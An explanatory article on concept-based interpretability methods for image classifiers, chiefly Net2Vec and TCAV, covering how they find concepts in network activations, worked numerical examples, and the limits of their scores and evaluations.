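# Concept-based explanations such as TCAV and Net2Vec: what they show and whether they help users

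## Concepts, activations and the three ways of testing an explanation

Concept-based explanations use familiar terms, such as "striped" or "wheel", to describe what a neural network has learned or what influences its predictions. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. Most work on these explanations concerns networks that classify photographs. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) locates a concept among a network's internal units. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which scores how a concept influences the prediction of a class. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty such methods, calls both papers cornerstones of the field.

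### Inside an image classifier

AlexNet, the network Fong and Vedaldi mainly studied, takes a photograph and returns a probability for each of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It computes the answer in stages called layers. The first layer works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the numbers from the layer before it. The numbers a layer computes for a given photograph are its activations. The last layer produces one score per category, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities.

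Many of the layers are convolutional, which means they consist of filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the layer applies at every position of its input. The output is a map, with high numbers where the image matches the pattern the weights respond to and low numbers elsewhere. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 filters, each producing a map of 13 by 13 positions, so one photograph produces 43,264 activations. Net2Vec keeps the maps because they preserve where in the picture a response occurred. TCAV puts all of a layer's activations into one list and treats the photograph as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation.

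Engineers do not choose what each filter in a classifier responds to. Training adjusts the weights until the final answers are correct, and any meaning the intermediate activations have is a by-product. This is why the activations are hard to interpret even though the classifier's output is easy to read.

An older and simpler way to explain a prediction is the saliency map, which skips the middle altogether. Write $h_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ on photograph $x$, and $x_{a,b}$ for the pixel at position $(a,b)$. The map shows

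$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

for every pixel, that is, how fast the score for class $k$ changes when that one pixel changes a little. Drawn as a picture, it marks the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive. Related methods cover up patches of the image, measure the change in the score and arrive at the same kind of heat map.

Researchers often say that a heat map shows which part of an image affected a model's answer, but not why. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on ImageNet that labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". A heat map can highlight the part of the picture behind that answer, but the viewer has to guess which property of that part produced it. The paper's concept-based method pointed to "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and to "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they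 clear snow. This explanation is plausible and, unlike a bright patch on a heat map, could be tested and found wrong.

Kim and colleagues add two complaints about saliency maps. Each map covers one picture, so anyone who wants to know how a network treats cats in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. Users also cannot use a map to test a question of their own. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, that does not show how much ears matter to the class "cat".

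### What counts as a concept

Definitions of "concept" in the literature are loose. Li's textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* allows any abstraction, "such as a color, an object, or even an idea". *Beyond Attribution* (2024) says the key requirement is that a concept mean something to the end user. In practice, the methods need something narrower, a property that somebody can label in the data.

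The labels come in two main forms. For TCAV, the user collects examples of the concept. Kim and colleagues suggest defining "curly" with a set of pictures of hairstyles and textures. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and in some of the experiments a concept consisted of 30 images from a search engine. Net2Vec can also use whole-image labels, but its main task uses outlines, where somebody has marked the pixels in each picture that belong to the concept, such as a wheel. Fong and Vedaldi took their outlines from BRODEN, an existing collection of over 60,000 images. A set of labelled examples of either kind is called a probe dataset. The method runs it through the trained network and looks for what distinguishes the activations of inputs with the concept from those of inputs without it.

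These methods define a concept by a set of example pictures rather than by a written definition, so the concept includes whatever the examples happen to share. If every picture in a "striped" set shows an animal on grass, then grass becomes part of the concept "striped". Two analysts who collect different pictures for the same word therefore define different concepts.

*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) examined how well single learned vectors for concepts such as "wheel" accounted for individual pictures. Pictures that a vector accounted for equally well were similar in wheel size, orientation and type of vehicle, and Net2Vec tended to capture the larger wheels. The vector represented certain views of wheels more than wheels in general. Abstract concepts are even harder to represent, and Li warns that one like "happiness" needs many more examples than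 a texture does.

### Supplied concepts, discovered concepts and bottleneck models

Net2Vec and TCAV both examine a trained network for concepts that a person has named in advance, so they will miss the decisive property if nobody thought to test it. A second group of methods therefore searches for concepts automatically. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations) cuts the images of a class into segments and clusters the segments with similar activations. CRAFT breaks the activations of image crops into a small number of recurring components. A person then looks at the pictures in each group and decides what, if anything, to call it.

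Concept bottleneck models instead build the concepts into the network before training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts a list of named concepts from the input and $f$ predicts the answer from that list alone. In one of the paper's two applications, the input is a knee X-ray, the list holds ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, they can correct that entry, which an ordinary network would not have, and the model updates the grade.

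The bottleneck models lost little or no accuracy in these tests. On the X-rays, the best ones had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 on the severity grade, against 0.441 for a standard network. On a task with 200 species of birds, the best one misclassified 19.9 per cent of the photographs, against 17.5 per cent for a standard network. A larger drawback is that somebody has to label the concepts throughout the training data, though later researchers have reduced this work by converting ordinary networks after training, as *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) recounts.

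A method that inspects a finished network can only find what the network happened to learn. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the ten findings out of the standard network with a linear formula and got an average error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

The bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends on the listed values, but the value labelled "bone spur" may not reflect the bone spur in the picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

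### Encoded and used

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. A simple formula applied to the activations of some layer may well recover how bright each photograph is, since brightness affects most of the numbers in the network. But brightening a photograph may not change the network's answer. In that case, the activations encode brightness, but the network does not use it to make its prediction. This example is invented, but experiments have produced similar cases.

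Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each showed one shape in one texture and one colour, with the three properties statistically independent. They trained networks to classify one property, such as shape, then froze them and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the other two from the activations. The probes did better than the one-in-seven accuracy expected from guessing, although training had made the irrelevant properties harder to decode than they were at the start. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, a probe could identify the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. A probe can therefore detect a property that the network has not learned to rely on.

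The same holds for text. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. A probe then predicted the tense of new sentences from the simplest model's representations of them with 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 82.4 per cent when the same model was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word representations the models started with. In a comparison on the full task, replacing these with random ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent.

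In a recent example, by contrast, the information would have been useful. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in trials where a language model gave a wrong answer, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance.

To show that a model uses a concept, one has to change the concept and measure the effect on the output. Elazar and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), erased a property from a model's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. They concluded that a probe's success does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas and Nair (2026) change the picture instead. They find the region that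 shows the concept, mask it and record the change in the model's output. Masking can bias the result because the filler adds something new to the picture, as Fel and colleagues point out for an earlier method. TCAV pushes the activations very slightly in the direction of the concept, whereas Net2Vec mostly measures what is encoded.

"Used" describes what the model does, even when the concept does not cause the outcome being predicted. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which often accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. A model can still use swelling to predict arthritis, and an explanation that reports this is correct about the model.

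### Three levels of evaluation

An explanation can be right about the model and still not help anyone. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels, based on whether people take part and how realistic their task is. Suppose an ordinary network grades knee X-rays, and a concept explanation reports how much "bone spur" contributed to each image's grade.

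Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher could mask the bone spurs in each image and check whether the grade drops most where the explanation gave them the most weight. This measures faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Functionally grounded evaluation is inexpensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation. They also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

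In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. For example, volunteers without medical training could study some X-rays with the model's grades and the explanations, then predict the model's grades for new X-rays. Their accuracy measures the model's simulatability, and a prediction is correct if it matches the model's grade, even when the model is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include a weaker test, in which people choose the better of two explanations. This test measures preference, and people may prefer an explanation that teaches them nothing.

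Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real task. Here radiologists would grade patients' X-rays, some with the explanation and some without, and the researcher would count their errors. This is the most expensive level and the only one that directly tests the system in its intended use. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives nearly the same example, in which doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and adds that their performance should be compared with a reasonable baseline.

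Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Volunteers may not understand a faithful explanation, and volunteers who can predict the model's grades may still be unable to tell which grades are wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the links between the levels among the field's open problems and write that, in the meantime, "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". A masking experiment can support a claim about the model, but not the claim that radiologists benefit.

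That last kind of claim is about user value, which here means a measured gain for a specified person at a specified task that is due to the explanation. Studies most easily fail to show that the explanation caused the gain. If radiologists with the model and its explanations outperform radiologists with neither, the model's grades alone may account for the difference, so the comparison has to be with radiologists who see the grades without the explanations. Who uses the explanation also matters. Koh and colleagues report that their models become substantially more accurate when somebody corrects the predicted concepts, but they simulated the corrections from the true labels. They did not test whether a working radiologist would notice the same mistakes and have time to fix them.

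Other kinds of gain also count if someone has measured them, such as an engineer finding a fault in a classifier sooner. A 2022 review raised the question of whether the published results on Net2Vec demonstrate a technical ability, such as finding "wheel" in a layer of a network, or whether anyone has shown that the explanations help users. The same question applies to TCAV and the later methods.

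## How Net2Vec locates a concept in a network's filters

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) searched trained networks for individual filters that respond strongly where a concept appears in a picture and weakly elsewhere. In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi kept most of that procedure but replaced the single filter with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer.

### Matching one filter to one concept

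The search needs images already labelled with many concepts. Bau and colleagues built BRODEN, the probe dataset that Net2Vec later reused, by merging five existing collections. They combined synonyms under one English word, kept only labels with at least ten example images and gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. BRODEN's 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Labels can overlap, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

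The method then turns each filter into a detector that is either on or off. It runs the images through the network, collects the filter's activations at every position and sets a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of them exceed. The positions above the threshold form a mask, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and compares with the outline a person drew.

Net2Vec measures how well the mask matches the true region by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If the mask covers 40 pixels, the true region covers 50, and they share 30, then together they cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, and the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. The IoU ranges from 0, when the mask misses the region completely, to 1, when the two match exactly.

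Single filters usually score far below 0.5. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector for a concept if its IoU over the whole dataset exceeds 0.04, and the examples on their project website for ResNet, a much deeper network than AlexNet, range from 0.087 to 0.293. A filter with a low IoU can still be a useful detector, because imprecise edges lower the score. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter with an IoU of only 0.09 for "airplane". Its strongest activation in a picture still separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the others with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

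In the 2017 study, paid online raters checked some of the labels. For each filter, they saw 15 images with the regions of strongest response highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. These percentages cover only filters that people had already interpreted, and they measure how well a label fits the filter's strongest responses. The raters were not given a task in which they could use the labels.

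Bau and colleagues tested whether almost any combination of activations would match one of the 1,197 concepts. They replaced the 256 filters of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures preserved all the information in the layer, so the rest of the network, suitably adjusted, could give exactly the same answers. The number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 per cent. Single filters therefore match more concepts than random mixtures do, but a mixture selected for a particular concept might still match it better than any single filter.

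### From one filter to a weighted combination

Fong and Vedaldi begin by arguing that a layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts the network may need to make sense of a complicated scene. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 filters, and BRODEN alone lists more than four times as many concepts. If each filter stood for one concept, most of those concepts would have no filter, so a network that encodes them must combine filters. The argument assumes that the network does encode that many concepts, which counting alone cannot establish.

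Net2Vec tests the idea by learning one weight per filter for each concept. As in Network Dissection, a filter counts as on at a position if its activation $A_k(x)$ exceeds its threshold $T_k$. The method adds up the weights of the filters that are on and passes the sum through the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}\big(A_k(x)>T_k\big)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

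Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the filter is on and 0 if it is off. For example, a layer might have three filters whose weights for "wheel" are 1.2, −0.5 and −0.4. At a pixel where filters 1 and 3 are on, the sum is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the sigmoid gives 0.69. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the pixel counts as wheel. At a pixel where only filter 3 is on, the sum is −0.4, the sigmoid gives 0.40, and the pixel counts as background. A negative weight lets a filter count as evidence against the concept. If one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, the formula reduces to the single-filter method.

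Net2Vec can mark where a concept is because it uses the same weights at every position. The calculation amounts to adding a very small filter on top of the layer (a 1×1 convolution, as Schwalbe notes).

To find the weights, the method starts from the outlines and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss. Let $L$ be 1 for a pixel inside the outline and 0 for a pixel outside it. The loss at that pixel is

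$$-\big[\alpha\,M\,L+(1-\alpha)(1-M)(1-L)\big]$$

and training minimises its total over the picture, averaged over the training images. The factor $\alpha$ is one minus the average share of the picture that the concept covers. If wheels cover 5 per cent of a typical picture, $\alpha$ is 0.95, and an error on a wheel pixel costs 19 times as much as an error on a background pixel. Without this correction, an empty mask would be right about 95 per cent of the pixels.

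Fong and Vedaldi call this loss binary cross-entropy, but the standard version takes logarithms of $M$ and $1-M$, and theirs does not. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) call it "pseudo-BCE" in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. They point out that the standard loss is convex for a linear formula like this one, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. The Net2Vec loss lacks that guarantee, so a low score can come from failed training even when the layer contains the information.

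Net2Vec's final score, the set IoU, is the sum of the shared areas over all test images divided by the sum of the combined areas. Suppose the test images are the one from the worked example above and a second one in which the concept covers 10 pixels but the mask is empty. The set IoU is 30/(60 + 10) = 0.43, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.25. Large regions dominate the set IoU, so it can be fairly high even when the mask misses the concept completely in many images.

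Net2Vec uses only images that contain the concept for both training and scoring. Weights for "wheel" that also respond to round clocks are therefore penalized only when a clock and a wheel appear in the same image. Network Dissection is stricter here because it also counts a filter's responses in images that lack the concept but have other labels of the same category.

BRODEN outlines 682 of the concepts, but it labels scenes and textures only for the image as a whole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a second task, classification, in which the method decides only whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. The method averages each filter's activations over the map, without a threshold, and learns a weight for each average, plus a constant. For this task, the training and test sets are split equally between images with and without the concept. The task covers 1,189 concepts, leaving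 out eight scenes that had no test images.

### How many filters a concept takes

Fong and Vedaldi found that in AlexNet the learned combinations of filters beat the best single filter on average, on both tasks and in every layer. Even for simple concepts such as colours, the combinations did up to four times as well.

In AlexNet's first layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 91.6 per cent of the outlined concepts, but by the fifth layer this had dropped to 75.7 per cent. Most of the exceptions had fewer than a hundred training images or covered less than one per cent of the picture. On the classification task, 103 of the 133 exceptions in the fifth layer had at most 20 positive examples. These cases look like failures of the learning procedure, since a combination can always match a single filter by giving that filter all the weight. They are therefore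 poor evidence that a quarter of the concepts are each encoded in a single filter.

To find out how many filters a concept needs, the researchers trained weights for all the filters, then kept the $F$ filters with the largest absolute weights and trained new weights for those alone, repeating this for different values of $F$. In the fifth layer, outlining worked best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification performance levelled off at around 50 filters for most categories, though scenes needed only about 15.

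The same concept can thus need different numbers of filters for different tasks, and the numbers for outlining partly reflect how difficult the training was. Performance on parts and materials peaked at 8 filters and then fell, although extra filters cannot make the best available mask worse. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable training. So 8 is a reasonable estimate of how many filters are enough to find a wheel, but not a count of the filters that store it.

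Some filters also respond to several concepts. Filter 66 in the fifth layer, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. About 15 per cent of the filters in the first layer were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts in outlining and at least 30 in classification. This is partly because every concept has one best filter, and the first layer has so few filters that each is the best for an average of 10.7 concepts in outlining and 18.6 in classification. The uneven distribution is more informative. In most layers, a substantial share of the filters were not the best for any concept.

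The pattern also held for VGG16 and GoogLeNet, trained on either ImageNet or photographs of places. It was stronger in versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for instance by tracking objects in video. In those versions, combinations of filters improved on single filters by a factor of five to six, compared with two to four in the networks trained with labels.

Differences in map resolution can distort comparisons between networks. GoogLeNet scored below VGG16 at the last convolutional stage, where its maps have only 7 by 7 positions and VGG16's have 14 by 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 by 14 positions scored higher than VGG16. A coarse map limits how closely any mask can follow an outline, so part of the gap at the last stage came from resolution rather than from what the networks had learned.

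### Concepts as vectors

The weights for a concept, one per filter, form a vector that Fong and Vedaldi call the concept's embedding. They compare embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the fifth layer, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) with the weights learned from outlines, and "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) with the classification weights. This difference makes sense because a paw is good evidence that a picture contains a dog, but outlining the paw leaves out most of the dog.

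Language researchers had earlier found that adding and subtracting word vectors can produce analogies, and Fong and Vedaldi tried the same with their embeddings. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", and "tree" minus "wood" came closest to "plant", followed by "flower". The similarities were weak, however, with "sky" at a cosine of 0.17 and the runner-up, "patio", at 0.10. "Person" minus "torso" gave "foot" and "hand", then "grass" at almost the same level. These results suggest that the vectors share some structure with the meanings of the words, but a handful of examples cannot show how often the arithmetic works.

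Embeddings from two networks cannot be compared directly, because filter 12 in one network has no connection with filter 12 in another. The researchers therefore computed the similarity of every pair of concepts within each network, then compared these tables of similarities. They included two outside references, WordNet (a dictionary that links words by meaning) and Word2Vec (word vectors learned from text). The classification embeddings matched these references better than the outlining embeddings did.

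### Beyond the most striking pictures

Papers on single filters commonly show the images to which a filter responds most strongly. Fong and Vedaldi object that these images make a filter look more consistent than it is. For many photographs that contained the concept, the best single filter had an IoU of 0, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. This is unsurprising, because only 0.5 per cent of a filter's activations pass the threshold. A map in AlexNet's fifth layer has 169 positions, so an average of 0.85 positions pass per photograph.

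The Net2Vec paper proposes showing examples from the whole range of IoU scores. It sorts the images by IoU and picks one at every tenth of the distribution. For "dog" and "airplane", the masks from the learned combination of filters were mostly recognisable even near the bottom of the range, while those from the best single filter were mostly recognisable only towards the top. This is fairer than showing only the best images, but it still leaves out complete failures, because the sample includes only images with an IoU above 0.

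Using one combination of filters per concept can also mislead, because it averages over everything the word covers. Mikriukov and colleagues instead fitted a separate vector, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), to each picture and studied how these vectors are distributed. They kept Net2Vec's loss but used the activations themselves rather than on/off values. They also tested newer networks, and three of their six models use transformers, which Net2Vec did not cover. Transformers compare patches of the image with each other.

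In the two networks built to locate objects, the vectors for "car" formed groups for nearby, middle-distance and distant cars. Only the first two groups appeared in the four image classifiers. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet mostly shows objects close up and deep layers of classifiers have coarse maps. Concepts also overlapped, with more than a fifth of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonging to a different concept. The researchers examined the overlap between "car", "bus" and "truck" and found that some regions had two conflicting labels and that the "truck" category included vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

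Splitting a concept into groups did not greatly improve the masks. Averages of the vectors within a group did about as well as Net2Vec or slightly better, even though the comparison used the best-matching group for each concept. The average over all pictures of a concept did worse than Net2Vec, and single filters did worst. The individual vectors scored higher, but each was scored on the same picture whose outline it had learned from. Local embeddings are mainly useful for revealing variety and confusion that a single vector averages out. They still require outlined examples and, like Net2Vec, describe what a layer encodes.

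### Whether the network uses what it encodes

A high set IoU on new images is good evidence that a layer encodes a concept. Schwalbe describes this kind of performance as a proxy for how well the layer encodes the information. A low score is harder to interpret. The concept may be missing, but the score could also be low because there were too few examples or the map was too coarse. The layer may also encode the concept in a way that a weighted sum cannot detect, which Fong and Vedaldi name as a limitation of their method.

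Neither result shows that the network uses the concept, since the classifier never applies Net2Vec's weights. In their 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues tested dependence directly by switching off filters in a VGG16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They removed filters in the last convolutional layer one at a time and found that the four that most affected the network's ability to recognise ski resorts were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four set to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. With the 20 most important filters off, it fell to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed. When they instead kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was 77.7 per cent.

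This is strong evidence that the network uses those filters to recognise ski resorts, but weaker evidence that it uses "snow", because a filter labelled "snow" may also respond to other things, and setting it to zero removes those responses too. Settling the question for a Net2Vec concept would require removing the weighted combination from the activations and seeing which predictions change. Fong and Vedaldi did not run that experiment or test their explanations on people.

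## How TCAV scores a concept's influence on a class

Like Net2Vec, TCAV finds a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept, but it then measures how the network's output changes when the activations move in that direction. It produces one number for each combination of concept, class and layer, such as "striped", "zebra" and a layer halfway through the network.

### From example pictures to a direction

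To test "striped" with the method of Kim and colleagues, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, which would be a straight line if the layer had only two activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

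The original code uses a linear support vector machine by default, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. It also offers logistic regression. A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. The worked example below uses this method because it can be done by hand.

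The classifier's accuracy on pictures it has not seen indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. The next step addresses whether the prediction uses it, a distinction that Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) also make in *α-TCAV*. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report a typical accuracy of 80 to 95 per cent in *Explaining Explainability*. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the procedure still produces a score, but the score has little to do with the concept.

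### Sensitivity and the score

Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations at layer $l$ for picture $x$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class $k$. With $v_C^l$ as the CAV for concept $C$, the conceptual sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

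The fraction is the change in the logit when the activations move a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV, divided by that distance. It equals the dot product of the CAV with the gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$, the list of rates at which the logit changes with each activation, so it can be computed without moving the activations. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but for one pixel at a time.

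The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. If $X_k$ is the set of pictures labelled $k$, then

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

For example, in a layer with only two activations, the striped pictures might have average activations of (4, 3) and the random pictures (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The analyst then computes the gradient of the zebra logit for five pictures of zebras.

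| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.3) | −0.06 + 0.24 | 0.18 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. A step of length 0.1 along the CAV would raise the zebra logit by about 0.06 for picture 1 and lower it by about 0.02 for picture 3. As Li explains, the sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees.

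A score near 1 means moving towards the concept raises the logit for almost every picture in the class, and a score near 0 usually means it lowers the logit for almost every picture. A score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent sign, though it may still be large. For example, a concept that strongly raises the logit for half the zebras and strongly lowers it for the other half scores 0.5.

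The formula also uses the logit rather than the probability. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit a little and the tiger logit a lot, the probability of "zebra" can fall even though the sensitivity for zebra is positive.

### Sign without size

Dividing all five gradients in the table by 100 would make the zebra logit a hundred times less sensitive to stripes, but the score would still be 0.8. Multiplying only the third gradient by ten would change that picture's sensitivity from −0.2 to −2 and lower the average sensitivity of the five pictures from 0.18 to −0.18, but the score would not change.

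The score therefore cannot rank concepts by how much they matter. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "grass" and "dimples", which could have identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributed far more to the prediction. Each bar in a chart of TCAV scores measures how consistent a concept's influence is across pictures, although the chart looks like one of importance.

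One reason to prefer the sign is that raw sensitivities from different layers or networks are hard to compare. Doubling all of a layer's activations and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them leaves every answer of the network unchanged, but it halves every sensitivity and does not change its sign. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how concepts affect the behaviour of language-processing models, used the raw sensitivities instead of the count.

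Because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, its score is hard to interpret when a concept has no influence. If a network ignores a concept completely, every sensitivity is exactly zero. Zero is not positive, so the formula gives a score of 0, the same as for a concept that always counts against the class. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) instead gives 0.5 as the expected score for a network that is insensitive to the concept. Both values can be right, because a CAV estimated from a limited number of pictures is almost never exactly perpendicular to the gradients. Small errors in the CAV then determine the signs, so an irrelevant concept can get almost any score in a single run.

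Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the hard count with a smooth one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve rises. A sensitivity far above zero counts as nearly 1, one far below zero as nearly 0, and one close to zero as about a half. With $\alpha = 5$, the five zebras score 0.71 before the division by 100 and 0.50 after it. However, the version they recommend for whole classes first divides each sensitivity by an estimate of its sampling error. That error scales with the gradient, so the division by 100 cancels out. The recommended score is useful for judging how confident one can be about the sign of the sensitivities, but it still does not measure how strongly the concept affects the logit.

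### When the rest of the network is linear

The score can vary between 0 and 1 only because different pictures have different gradients. In the last stage of many networks, they do not. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) set out the consequence in *E-TCAV*. Suppose that everything after the chosen layer amounts to a weighted sum plus a constant, so that the logit for activations $a$ is

$$h_k(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k$$

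The gradient is then $w_k$ for every picture, so the sensitivity is always $w_k\cdot v_C$. If this number is positive, all the pictures count and the score is 1. Otherwise, none of them count and the score is 0.

In the worked example, this would mean that all five zebras had the same gradient, say (0.5, −0.2). Each would have a sensitivity of 0.14, so the score would be 1. A shared sensitivity of 0.0001 would also give a score of 1. Replacing the zebra pictures with pictures of anything else would not change the score.

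This situation is common. In the image classifiers ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, an average-pooling layer near the end feeds directly into the final weighted sum. Aslam and colleagues trained one network of each type to tell blond hair from other hair in celebrity portraits, then tested the concept "necktie" for the non-blond class. At the pooling layer, the score was 1.000 in every run for all three networks. One layer earlier in DenseNet, CAVs from the usual support vector machine gave an average score of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.34. The perfect score at the pooling layer means only that one dot product was positive, so it is not the much stronger finding it appears to be.

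Aslam and colleagues use this result as a shortcut, since one dot product takes much less computation than a gradient for every picture. For interpretation, the dot product would be more informative than the 0 or 1 score. Average scores can also mislead at such a layer, because they measure the share of CAVs that have a positive dot product, not the share of zebra pictures whose logit rises. If an analyst trains ten CAVs for "striped" and seven have a positive dot product, the average score is 0.7.

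### What the significance test covers

Random photographs labelled "striped" would also yield a CAV and a score. To guard against such meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the training many times, typically 500, using the same concept pictures but a new batch of random pictures each time. Each run produces a slightly different CAV and its own score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain.

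The comparison value is 0.5 because scores average 0.5 over many pairs of random picture sets. Swapping the two sets in a pair reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2, and both orders are equally likely. In a later variant, which Li describes, the analyst compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on pairs of random sets instead of with a fixed 0.5. Li recommends at least ten random sets. Nicolson and colleagues also use random CAVs as their baseline.

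The test removes some bad results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for the class "zebra", and Kim and colleagues report that the test eliminated it. Li reproduces a demonstration from the TCAV software that used ten random sets of 50 pictures each. There, "dotted" again failed for zebras, while "striped" and "zigzagged" passed. Zebras do not have zigzags in the ordinary sense, so "zigzagged" may have passed because of what zigzags have in common with stripes.

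Passing the test is easy when there are many runs, however. The test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar{s}-0.5}{d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score, $d$ the standard deviation between runs and $n$ the number of runs. Take an average score of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With 10 runs, $t$ is 0.63, which is nowhere near significant. With 500 runs, $t$ is 4.47, and the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance is about one in 100,000. The concept is just as unimportant in both cases. A significant result therefore needs the score next to it, and even a score far from 0.5 reflects consistency rather than strength.

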